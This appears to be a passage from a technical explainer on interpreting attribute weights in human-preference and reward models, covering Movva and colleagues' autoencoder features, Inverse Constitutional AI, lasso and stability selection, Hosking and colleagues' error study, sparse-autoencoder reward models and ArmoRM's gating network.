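The largest effect on LMArena is a 31-point penalty for refusing a user's request. On HH-RLHF, replies lose 14 points if they engage with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing. These results don't necessarily mean that LMArena's users want unsafe replies and HH-RLHF's annotators don't.

That may be partly right. Movva and colleagues confirmed that high values of the LMArena feature went with refusals of toxic requests, and that annotators overwhelmingly chose the less safe reply. But the prompts differ too. The LMArena examples they print are mostly requests for sexual or grotesque fiction, while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime. The same person could want a chatbot to write crude stories but refuse to help with a burglary, and so contribute to both results.

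Since each dataset had its own autoencoder, Movva and colleagues ran a more direct comparison. They wrote a common list of attributes and had one language model judge which reply showed more of each in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Some attributes, such as giving a direct and specific answer, tended to help everywhere. Others changed sign:

| Attribute | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
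|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | Reddit, LMArena | PRISM, HH-RLHF |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

In PRISM, informal tone had the largest effect of any attribute on the list. The wording and the scorer were the same across datasets, so neither explains the changes in weights. But the people, prompts and replies all differed, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The same reader may welcome a joke in a Reddit thread but find it out of place in a conversation about abortion.

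Developers often train on a mixture of datasets. If jokes have a positive weight in one dataset and a negative weight in another, their weight in the mixture depends on how many pairs each dataset contributes. It could be close to zero, even though neither group of people was indifferent to jokes.

A fairly small number of pairs can also have a large influence. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a preference model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark where random guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other questions. The same change moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on a leaderboard computed from the votes.

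### The sustainability result

On Community Alignment, replies that emphasise sustainability and eco-friendly options have a predicted win rate 34 points lower. After reading the pairs, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected reply recommended renting or thrift shopping for the planet's sake. Another asked for help building a website, and the rejected reply began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Movva and colleagues doubt that the lower win rate reflects a dislike of environmentalism, because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centre or left-leaning.

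Movva and colleagues didn't test this explanation by rating how relevant sustainability was to each prompt, but other rows in their table support it. Replies gain 20 points if they don't emphasise community ties, 19 if they don't emphasise technological solutions, and 14 if they avoid economic framing. They lose 25 points if they include cultural or spiritual reflections. It is hard to think of a political outlook that rejects all of these themes. It is much more plausible that the model, when prompted for diverse values, inserted themes that users hadn't asked about, and that users preferred replies that stuck to the question. On this explanation, the sustainability feature picks up the effect of an omitted attribute, relevance to the prompt.

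Annotators' views probably still have some effect on the weight on sustainability. It differs significantly with their politics and country, although Movva and colleagues don't report which groups have the larger weights. At least one annotator praised a restaurant recommendation for its locally sourced and sustainable ingredients. In a dataset about food or energy use, the weight could well be positive.

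Movva and colleagues warn in a footnote that their features may not cause people's choices, and add that a model can learn from a feature whether or not it is causal. A preference model trained on Community Alignment might therefore penalise any mention of sustainability, including in reply to a question about home insulation. The pattern in the choices (claim 2) would then be part of the model's rule (claim 1), and the model would apply it to prompts where the pattern no longer holds.

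### How much the attributes leave out

Movva and colleagues measured how much of people's choices the features account for by comparing the features' AUC with that of a neural preference model fine-tuned on the same data. The AUC is the chance that a model gives option 1 a higher probability in a randomly chosen comparison that option 1 won than in one that it lost. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the share of the signal captured is the features' gain over 0.5 divided by the neural model's gain.

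| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, neural model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

On HH-RLHF, the features leave out most of what predicts people's choices, so their weights could have substantial omitted-variable bias. LMArena's 93% is more reassuring, but it is a share of what the neural model could predict. An AUC of 0.716 is modest, and something both models missed could still affect the weights.

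Sharma and colleagues' 24 named attributes predicted choices on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF almost as well as a large preference model, so the low figure for that dataset doesn't show that people's reasons there are hard to put into words. Their list included attributes that depend on the prompt, such as relevance and agreement with the user, whereas the autoencoder saw only the replies. Movva and colleagues suggest that missing information about the prompt, such as whether a reply is correct for that question, explains part of the gap. When they let an embedding-based model combine features of the prompt and the reply, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

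*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a dataset with written rules instead of weights. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues showed a language model individual pairs of replies and the person's choice in each, and asked for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They grouped similar principles and kept one from each group. A language model then applied each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one reply or marking the principle as irrelevant. They ranked the principles by correct votes minus incorrect votes and kept the best few.

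To check that the rules followed the data rather than the language model's own biases, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the choices in a dataset of 648 pairs and derived rules from half of it. Given those rules, GPT-4o agreed with 61% of the reversed choices in the other half, compared with 34% for a language model without them. The researchers describe the list of rules as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the choices, so a different list might do just as well.

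The ranking of principles also depends on which pairs are in the dataset. A principle that applies to 60% of pairs and is right in 55% of those gets a net 6 correct votes per 100 pairs. One that applies to 12% of pairs and is right in 70% of those gets 4.8, although it is more accurate when it applies. By default, the method discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. Movva and colleagues found their feature for engaging with violent or illegal requests in 9% of HH-RLHF pairs, so a principle about it might be discarded.

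Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten attributes from each method per dataset. They first ran a separate regression for each method's ten attributes, with length as a control. Across the datasets, 43 of their method's 50 attributes had statistically significant weights, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both methods' attributes in the same regression, the numbers fell to 34 and 21.

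Movva and colleagues' method found more specific attributes, including the ones for refusals and sustainability, which the other method missed. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, the two methods tied with eight significant attributes each, and in the joint regression the other method kept all eight while theirs kept four. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that counting significant attributes isn't the only way to judge such methods, and that the two may be complementary. The weights again depended on the list in the joint regression, where 16 attributes lost significance.

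### Averaging over people who disagree

A single set of weights for a dataset also averages over the people in it. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of +0.5 on informal tone and 40% have a weight of −1.0. Most of them like informal tone, but the average weight is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.0 = −0.1, a mild dislike, because the minority's preference is twice as strong.

The sign of the average weight depends on who takes part. The average is zero when two thirds of the people belong to the first group. It would be +0.05 in a dataset where that group makes up 70%, so two datasets could give opposite signs without anyone changing their mind. People who judge more pairs also have more influence on a pooled regression. If the smaller group made half the choices, the pooled weight would be about −0.25.

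Political scientists have argued over the same problem in conjoint experiments, which ask people to choose between invented candidates with randomly varied attributes. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, which is how much an attribute changes a candidate's chance of being chosen, averaged over respondents and the candidates' other attributes. Researchers often take it to show what the majority wants. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that it can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers, even if every respondent chooses rationally.

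*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* argues that the average is a meaningful way to combine individual preferences. An earlier version, *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections*, states that the average measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, however much voters differ.

Both sides are right about the example of informal tone. When two replies are otherwise equal, the informal one wins 62% of the time among the 60% of people who like informality and 27% among the rest, or 48% overall. The average weight therefore correctly implies that a company that wants to win the most votes should make its chatbot slightly more formal. But it doesn't support the claim that most people prefer formal replies. The dispute is over whether the weight describes the overall vote or the majority's preference, and a table headed "what people value" usually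 doesn't specify which.

Movva and colleagues measured how much people's weights differ in the Community Alignment dataset, where many annotators judged enough pairs to estimate weights for each of them. Their random-slopes model assumes that people's weights on an attribute follow a bell curve, and estimates the curve's average and standard deviation. They fitted a separate regression for each annotator and then combined the results, allowing for the sampling error in each. The last column of the table is calculated from their printed figures.

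| Attribute | Average weight | Spread | People with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The spread on paragraphs is by far the largest, and the next largest is 0.22. Movva and colleagues put the share of annotators who prefer paragraphs at 18%, close to the table's figure, which is calculated from rounded numbers. Some of the spread in any attribute could come from annotators who choose more consistently and so have larger weights overall, but differences in consistency can't reverse the sign of a weight.

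The average weights for outdoor activities and informal tone are both close to zero, so a reader needs the spread to tell the two attributes apart. The spread for outdoor activities is small, which means almost everyone is nearly indifferent to them. Informal tone has an average of −0.1 but a spread of about 0.73, because hardly anyone is indifferent to it.

Even the spread would not have shown that most people like informal tone. A bell curve is symmetrical, so a model that assumes one always puts at least half of the people on the same side of zero as the average. With an average of −0.1 and a spread of 0.73, it would estimate that about 45% of people like informal tone, when the true figure is 60%. To find such a majority, researchers would need to examine the individual weights or use a model that allows for separate groups.

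Researchers can also compare weights across known groups. Movva and colleagues tested whether the weights on Community Alignment varied with annotators' characteristics. They found that the weight on paragraphs differed significantly by age, gender and education, while the weight on cultural or spiritual reflections varied most clearly with politics.

A shared weight on paragraphs predicted people's choices nearly as well as individual weights did, even though it had the wrong direction for almost a fifth of the people it was applied to. Movva and colleagues fitted shared weights on the less active annotators, then adjusted the paragraph weight for each of the others, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This raised the AUC on the person's remaining conversations by at most 1.1%, although people differed more on paragraphs than on any other attribute.

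## Sparsity penalties: what a zero weight means

Researchers often start with more attributes than they want to report, then shorten the list with a sparsity penalty, which sets some weights to exactly zero. A zero weight means that the model ignores the attribute. It is much weaker evidence that people ignore it, because an attribute they respond to can still get a zero if it overlaps with other attributes, is rare, or has noisy scores, or if the penalty is strong.

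### How the penalty produces exact zeros

Ordinary logistic regression minimises the average log loss, where the log loss of one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The lasso, or L1 penalty, adds a charge for the total size of the weights and minimises

average log loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|).

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the penalty has no effect, and when λ is high enough, every weight becomes zero.

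Suppose the attributes are standardised and uncorrelated, and most comparisons are fairly close. If c is the weight that an attribute would get without a penalty, the lasso gives it approximately

sign(c) × max(|c| − t, 0),

where the threshold t is about 4λ. This is the soft-threshold rule, and it is exact in linear regression. Each weight moves towards zero by t, and any weight smaller than t becomes zero. The reason is that increasing a weight costs λ per unit however small the weight is, while the gain in fit is proportional to the distance still left to c. For a small c, the gain is less than the cost from the start, so the weight never leaves zero.

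A ridge, or L2, penalty instead grows with the squares of the weights. Its pull toward zero weakens as a weight approaches zero, so it shrinks weights without setting them to exactly zero. In the table, the lasso has a threshold of 0.15, and the ridge penalty shrinks each weight by a third.

| Attribute | No penalty | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
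| Politeness | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

People in this example do respond to politeness. A one-unit lead in politeness raises a reply's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 52.5%. The lasso also distorts the weights it keeps. Without a penalty, one unit of detail is worth about 1.7 units of correctness, but with the lasso it appears to be worth 2.3. Ridge preserves this ratio as long as the attributes are uncorrelated.

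The penalty's effect also depends on units. If a researcher doesn't standardise the scores, the threshold for each attribute is t divided by the variance of its differences. An attribute whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 then has a threshold 11 times as high, per unit, as one whose differences have a standard deviation of 1. Attributes that vary little are therefore the most likely to get a weight of zero.

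Many preference models use penalties that don't set any weights to zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit their named dimensions by ridge regression. Go and colleagues used cross-validation to choose between L1 and L2 penalties, and none of the 28 weights in their two published fits is zero.

### Near-duplicate attributes

Zero weights are harder to interpret when attributes overlap. In the earlier example, helpfulness and relevance had true weights of 0.25 each and a correlation of 0.95. Suppose scorer A rates helpfulness slightly more accurately than relevance, so fitting each attribute alone gives weights of 0.50 and 0.48. Scorer B has the opposite strengths. The table uses the same penalties as before and the formulas for linear regression.

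| Fit | Helpfulness, scorer A | Relevance, scorer A | Helpfulness, scorer B | Relevance, scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Lasso | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Ridge | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

With the lasso, a team using scorer A would report that relevance doesn't matter, while a team using scorer B would report the same about helpfulness. Statisticians had long noticed that the lasso tends to keep only one of several similar variables. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proved this for a simple case. When two variables measure the same hidden quantity equally well, with very little noise, the lasso tends to be equally likely to pick either one, and it then picks a variable outside the pair.

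Ridge comes closer to the true weights here, but only because those weights are equal. If people cared about helpfulness alone, with true weights of 0.5 and 0, and a scorer rated both attributes perfectly, ridge would still give about 0.22 and 0.18, and the lasso would again give 0.35 and 0. Each penalty therefore gives the same weights for two groups of people with quite different values.

### When the lasso finds the right list

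Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso will identify the attributes with non-zero true weights, given enough data. Roughly, it does so when no irrelevant attribute can stand in for the relevant ones at a lower total penalty.

To check an irrelevant attribute, an analyst would predict it from the relevant attributes by linear regression, then add up the coefficients, reversing the sign of each one whose attribute has a negative true weight. The total must be between -1 and 1 for every irrelevant attribute. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition and show that it is sufficient and almost necessary. They prove this for linear regression, but the logistic fit solves nearly the same problem when most comparisons are close.

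Their simplest example of failure has three variables and 1,000 observations. In terms of attributes, suppose people respond to detail and friendliness with true weights of 2 and 3, and the true weight on the scorer's helpfulness rating is 0. The helpfulness rating is two thirds of detail plus two thirds of friendliness plus some noise. The two coefficients add up to 4/3, which exceeds 1, so the condition fails. A weight of 1 on helpfulness predicts almost as well as a weight of two thirds on each of the other attributes, but it adds only 1 to the penalty, compared with 4/3. The lasso therefore picks helpfulness first, and no penalty strength makes it select exactly detail and friendliness. If the true weight on detail were −2 instead, the coefficients would cancel and the lasso could find the right attributes.

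Preference data tends to resemble the failing case, because good qualities of replies usually occur together and people usually like them all. Zhao and Yu also generated correlations at random and counted how often the condition held when all the true weights were positive. With 16 attributes, close to the 14 used by Go and colleagues, it held 93.7% of the time when two attributes were relevant, 44.9% when four were, and 8.9% when eight were. Real attribute scores won't have random correlations, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that the lasso is much safer when few attributes matter.

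With only two attributes, the condition always holds unless they are perfectly correlated. In the helpfulness and relevance example, both attributes would therefore get non-zero weights with enough data and a weaker penalty, although scoring errors could still split the total weight between them incorrectly.

### Choosing the penalty by prediction

Most researchers choose the penalty strength λ by cross-validation, keeping the value that best predicts held-out choices. That value is usually too small to remove every irrelevant attribute, because a penalty strong enough to do so would also shrink the large weights. Shrinking those harms predictions more than leaving tiny weights on a few irrelevant attributes.

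Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, used measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium to predict how fast it produced vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so the shuffled genes could have no real relation to the outcome. The lasso with a cross-validated penalty still gave nonzero weights to 14 of the shuffled genes.

Preference datasets usually have far more comparisons per attribute, which reduces the problem. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) estimates the associations of formatting, length and language features jointly from about 137,000 votes on a French chatbot arena. With that many votes, the standard error of a weight on a standardised, uncorrelated attribute would be about 0.005, so a penalty would hardly be needed to control noise and would mainly shorten the list of attributes.

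### Confidence intervals after selection

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the analyst picked the attributes before looking at people's choices. A lasso uses those choices to select the attributes, so an ordinary interval computed afterward from the same data can be badly wrong.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 comparisons and 14 uncorrelated attributes, none of which affects people's choices. Each unpenalised weight has a standard error of about 0.063. A lasso with a threshold of 0.13 will keep at least one attribute by chance in about 43% of such studies. If the researcher then refits the kept attributes to the same data without a penalty, each weight will be more than 0.13 from zero, with an interval of about ±0.12, so every interval will exclude the true value of zero.

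The weights of real but weak attributes are overestimated for the same reason. An attribute with a true weight of 0.1 would get a nonzero weight from this lasso in about a third of studies, mainly those in which chance had inflated its estimate. In those studies its refitted weight would average 0.17. Readers who see only the selected attributes will overestimate how much people respond to the weak ones.

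The cleanest remedy is to choose attributes with the lasso on half of the comparisons and refit them without a penalty on the other half. This removes the shrinkage and makes the intervals valid for the chosen list, but the intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as with all the data. The refitted weights also have omitted-variable bias from whatever the lasso dropped. In the example with scorer A, refitting helpfulness alone gives a weight of 0.50, twice its true weight.

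### Remedies for unstable lists

The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties. The L1 part can still produce zeros, and the L2 part encourages the model to keep or drop near-duplicate attributes together. With both of the earlier penalties in the example, scorer A's ratings give weights of about 0.16 for helpfulness and 0.12 for relevance. The list of kept attributes is steadier, but the penalty still mostly determines the split between the two.

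Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection runs the lasso on many random halves of the data (they suggest 100) and records how often it keeps each attribute. The analyst reports only the attributes kept in at least a chosen share of the runs, such as 90%. In the genetics example, at least four of the six real genes stood out much more clearly than with the ordinary lasso. A version that also randomised the penalty on each gene separated all six from the shuffled ones.

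Under some assumptions, including that the lasso is no worse than guessing, they also prove that the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) × p),

where p is the number of attributes, q is the average number that the lasso keeps in a run, and π is the cutoff. If the lasso keeps 6 of 87 attributes on average and the cutoff is 0.9, the bound is about 0.5. For a list of 14 from which it keeps three, the bound is 0.8, which offers little reassurance about a list of three. The method is more useful for long lists.

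According to *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024), earlier comparisons found that stability selection gave more stable lists than the lasso in most tested scenarios. But it can miss important attributes that are near-duplicates. If the lasso keeps helpfulness in half of the runs and relevance in the other half, neither passes a 90% cutoff, and the report will omit both. Faletto and Bien simulated 10 close measurements of one important hidden quantity, alongside 10 weaker real signals and 80 irrelevant variables. Stability selection ranked the 10 measurements below many of the weaker signals. They propose grouping similar variables and counting how often the lasso keeps at least one from each group. For preference models, this means reporting that helpfulness or relevance matters, without claiming to know which.

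### A lasso on ten kinds of error

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used a lasso to find out which errors lower people's ratings of chatbot replies. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error each of 900 texts contained, and another group rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The lasso minimised squared error instead of log loss because the outcome was a rating rather than a choice.

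Hosking and colleagues found nonzero weights for six of the ten kinds of error, though they write "almost all" in a caption. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller weights, so they concluded that overall ratings under-represent both.

The four kinds of error with zero weight each occurred in less than 1% of the texts, or fewer than nine of them. Hosking and colleagues expected harmfulness and poor grammar to affect ratings in general, and attributed the zero weights to the errors' rarity. The soft-threshold rule supports this explanation. They set the penalty to 0.01, and their weights are in rating points per error, which suggests that they didn't standardise the error marks. Under the usual software convention, the threshold for an error that is unrelated to the others is then 0.01 divided by the variance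 of its marks. This is about 0.11 points for an error in 10% of texts and about one point for an error in 1% of texts, so harmfulness could have reduced ratings by nearly a point and still received a zero weight.

The small weight on factual errors also depends on how well the crowdworkers spotted them, because noisier labels lead to a smaller weight. Agreement between annotators was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement.

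In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the chatbots hidden instructions to write more or less assertively. They annotated a subset of the replies themselves and compared their marks with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the reply was assertive. Assertiveness had a 0.68 correlation with overall quality ratings.

Missed errors tend to reduce the factuality weight. But if assertive replies both look more accurate and get higher ratings, leaving assertiveness off the list increases the weight through omitted-variable bias. The direction of the net bias is unclear, so the small weight can't show how much people mind factual errors. The 0.68 correlation also doesn't prove that assertiveness raises ratings, since better replies may simply sound more assertive, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge.

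More recent work also finds problems with human judgements of accuracy. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models rate each sentence of summaries from four benchmarks. People's overall labels matched the average sentence rating more closely than they matched the official rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Checking by hand, the researchers found errors in a substantial share of the summaries that people had labelled faithful.

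Newer studies have ranked the predictors of people's ratings differently. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) related attributes of models' explanations to people's preferences on two datasets and ranked the attributes with Shapley values instead of a lasso. Correctness was among the top predictors. This is compatible with the small weight that Hosking and colleagues found, because the tasks, attributes and measures of importance all differ.

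*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, though the study's survey of people's priorities had left it out. Which chatbot wrote a reply and where the reply appeared on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the features that corresponded to the survey raised this to 22.6%, adding only those the survey left out raised it to 23.1%, and adding both sets raised it to 25.6%. Readers can question a zero weight in a table, but they can't see from the table that an attribute was never included.

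### Sparse attributes and sparse weights

The word "sparse" means something different in reward models built on sparse autoencoders. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present one such model, SARM, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained an autoencoder on activations from halfway through a language model's layers. They then froze the autoencoder and trained a reward model that multiplies each feature's activation by a weight and adds up the results.

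The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the language model's internal state has numbers. For each reply, it keeps only the most strongly active features, and the number it keeps is 3/64 of the state's size. Llama 3 8B's state has 4,096 numbers, so the paper's settings work out to 65,536 features, with 192 (about 0.3%) active per reply. Two replies can therefore differ on at most 384 features, and only the features that differ contribute to the predicted choice, which makes a single decision fairly easy to inspect.

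SARM's sparsity applies to the attribute scores. Every feature has its own learned weight, and the training objective is the ordinary one for pairwise choices, with no term that pushes weights to zero. SARM may therefore have tens of thousands of non-zero weights, and the short list of active features for one reply doesn't show how many features matter across all replies. A feature that is never active in the preference data also gets no signal from people's choices, so its weight stays at its starting value unless the optimiser shrinks unused weights. If that value is not zero, the weight is uninformative about what people value, as a zero from a lasso can be.

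Zhang and colleagues tested the weights by multiplying the one on a safety-related feature by a constant. Scores for safe replies to safety prompts rose, while other scores barely changed. This is good evidence for claim 1 because it shows how the model's rule uses that feature, but it doesn't show that the feature affected people's choices.

*SparseRM* (2025) also starts from an autoencoder but keeps only the most prominent features for a given preference. In one example about truthfulness, four of the top ten features concerned whether statements were correct, and others included joking and concluding remarks. A feature missing from that list was not selected, whereas a feature missing from SARM's explanation of a reply was only inactive for that reply. Some designs apply sparsity to a gate, so which weights are used depends on the prompt.

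### The case for short lists

It is often reasonable to assume sparsity, meaning that only a few attributes affect choices. Paid annotators who judge many replies have little time for each one, and Hosking and colleagues note that annotators look for shortcuts and may rely on surface qualities that are easy to check. When the assumption holds, a sparsity penalty also makes better use of limited data. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) simulated choices from a known sigmoid model and found that an L1 penalty beat the unpenalised fit when few of the true weights were non-zero, especially with small samples.

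Short lists of attributes are also easier to check. At 20 scored examples per attribute, checking six attributes means reading 120 examples, which one person can do in an afternoon, while checking 87 would mean reading 1,740.

Dropping most attributes can have little effect on accuracy. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models judge pairs of replies on 87 attributes, then fitted weights to each model's judgments to predict reference labels, some of which came from people. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, all 87 attributes predicted 69.49% of held-out labels correctly, and the six with the largest weights predicted 68.58%.

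However, the six refitted weights had a cosine similarity of only 57% with the full set, where 100% would mean the same relative weights. Cao and colleagues also found that instructing the same model with a written list of six criteria made its judgements more accurate but moved its fitted weights further from the target.

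## Weights set by the prompt: gating and mixture-of-experts models

The models in the earlier sections apply the same weights to every prompt, so a single weight on jokes averages over prompts where people welcome them and prompts where they don't. A mixture-of-experts model adds a second network, the gate (or router), which takes the prompt as input and outputs weights for a set of scoring functions, called experts.

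Gate weights are harder to interpret than fixed weights, although they look more informative because they seem to show what people value in each situation, such as correctness in a medical question and warmth in a birthday message. Much of the evidence about these models concerns how well they predict choices.

### How ArmoRM works

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced an early example, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted a model whose score a person could break down by attribute. If 60% of a reply's score came from its length and 40% from its helpfulness, a developer could see that length counted for too much and change the mix.

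The researchers started with eight datasets in which people or language models had rated replies on a total of 19 attributes. About 200 annotators in the United States rated the replies in HelpSteer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4 rated the replies in UltraFeedback on five attributes, including truthfulness and honesty. Other datasets contain labels of replies as safe or unsafe, or ratings of computer code for style and readability. The researchers rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1. They kept the two attributes called helpfulness separate because the judges and the instructions differed.

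Next, they took a version of Llama 3 8B that an earlier project had trained as a preference model and froze its parameters. They used linear regression to predict the 19 ratings from the network's internal state after it read the prompt and the reply. Each reply had ratings only from its own dataset, so the fit ignored the missing ones. The fitted model outputs all 19 ratings for any reply, including a code-readability rating for a poem.

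Most of the predicted ratings rose with verbosity. To correct this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each one:

corrected rating = predicted rating − λ × predicted verbosity.

They chose λ separately for each attribute so that the corrected rating had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The corrected rating can still correlate with verbosity on other data.

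The gate is a small network that reads the frozen model's internal state for the prompt alone and outputs 19 numbers. A softmax function turns these into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each number and dividing the results by their total. A reply's score is the sum of its corrected ratings, each multiplied by its gate weight.

Only the last step uses choices between replies. With everything else frozen, the researchers trained the gate on pairs from ten datasets, using the formula

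P(option 1 chosen) = sigmoid(β × (score of option 1 − score of option 2)).

The multiplier β is a single number that starts at 100 and is trained along with the gate. A gate weight is a share of the total, so it has to be multiplied by β to give a change in log-odds.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the preference model that supplied its frozen network and 89.3 for a model with about 40 times as many parameters. In a test added to the published version of the paper, Wang, Xiong and colleagues replaced the gate with one fixed set of 19 weights, fitted in the same way, and the score fell to 84.9. Most of the difference came from difficult chat questions (62.3 with fixed weights and 76.8 with the gate) and reasoning (92.5 and 97.3). On easier chat questions, the fixed weights did slightly better (99.4 and 96.9).

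This is good evidence that prompt-dependent weights predict better, but the experiments in both versions measure only accuracy on RewardBench. They don't test whether the gate weights explain individual decisions or match what people say they want, although interpretability is the paper's main stated aim. *Interpretable* also describes only the attribute names, which come from the rating datasets. The LessWrong post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* looked at ArmoRM's 19 labelled components and concluded that labels are "necessary but not sufficient" for checking what the model measures.

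### What a gate weight leaves out

The gate sets its weights without any information about the replies, so a weight can't reflect how much the replies differ. Suppose expert A has a gate weight of 0.7 and scores reply 1 higher by 0.1, while expert B has a weight of 0.3 and scores reply 2 higher by 0.5. Expert A contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 in favour of reply 1, and expert B 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in favour of reply 2. Reply 2 wins by 0.08 because of the expert with the smaller weight.

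Fixed weights have the same limitation, but readers are more likely to overlook it with a gate. A fixed weight is obviously an average over many decisions, but because a gate weight is set for one prompt, readers can easily mistake it for the reason one reply beat the other.

The calculation of contributions also depends on the gate reading only what the two options share. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (*PrefMoE*, 2026) trained a model for robot control whose gate reads a recording of the robot's movements. The two recordings in a pair can therefore get different weights, and an expert can affect the outcome even if it gives both the same score. If it scores both at 5, and its weight is 0.6 for one recording and 0.2 for the other, it adds 2 to the gap between them. No single weight describes how much an expert counts in a comparison in such a model.

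### The same rankings from different weights

An expert's gate weight also depends on the scale of its scores. In the example, suppose we divide all of expert B's scores by five and multiply its weight by five to compensate. The weights are now 0.7 and 1.5, and dividing both by 2.2 so that they add up to 1 gives about 0.32 and 0.68.

| | Gate weight | Score difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
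| Expert A, original | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| Expert B, original | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.150 |
| Expert A, rescaled | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Expert B, rescaled | 0.68 | −0.10 | −0.068 |

Option 2 still scores higher, and the order of any two replies to this prompt is unchanged, because every reply's total score has been divided by the same 2.2. The divisor varies between prompts but is the same for all replies to a given prompt, so no ranking within a prompt changes. The gate can produce the new weights exactly by adding the logarithm of 5 to expert B's number before the softmax. Yet a reader would conclude from the first pair of weights that expert A matters more for this prompt, and from the second pair that expert B does.

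Expert B's contribution is about 2.1 times as large as expert A's in both versions. Ratios of contributions are therefore safe to report, but ratios of gate weights are safe only if something fixes the scale of each expert's scores.

ArmoRM's regression ties each predicted rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers froze the regression before they trained the gate, so the gate's training could not stretch one attribute's scale and shrink its weight. But the units still differ between attributes. According to the conversion on the model's web page, one point on HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4 equals 0.2 in ArmoRM's units, while a change from unsafe to safe can add up to 1. With equal gate weights on safety and HelpSteer's helpfulness, a complete change in safety would therefore count for as much as five points of helpfulness, although the helpfulness scale spans only four.

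Experts trained only on people's choices have no ratings to fix the scale of their scores. In the 2026 designs described below, the training formula partly fixes the scale by passing each expert's score difference through its own sigmoid, then averaging the resulting probabilities using the gate weights. Doubling an expert's scores makes its probabilities more extreme, which improves the fit only if its predictions are reliable enough. The scale therefore depends on how predictable the choices are for the prompts the expert handles. An expert for maths problems, where one answer is plainly right, may have much larger score differences than an expert for personal advice, where people disagree, in which case equal gate weights would not give the two equal influence.

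After training, these models also switch from averaging the experts' probabilities to averaging their scores. The two methods can favour different options. Suppose expert A has a weight of 0.7 and a score difference (option 1 minus option 2) of 1, and expert B has a weight of 0.3 and a difference of −5. The average probability that option 1 is preferred is 51%, but the average score difference is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so option 2 gets the higher final score.

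### Weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1

A softmax weight is always positive. If people prefer simpler replies to a certain kind of question, ArmoRM's weight on complexity can fall almost to zero, but it can't show that complexity counts against a reply. (An expert that learns from choices can get round this by giving simpler replies higher scores, so that the dislike is part of the expert rather than of its weight.)

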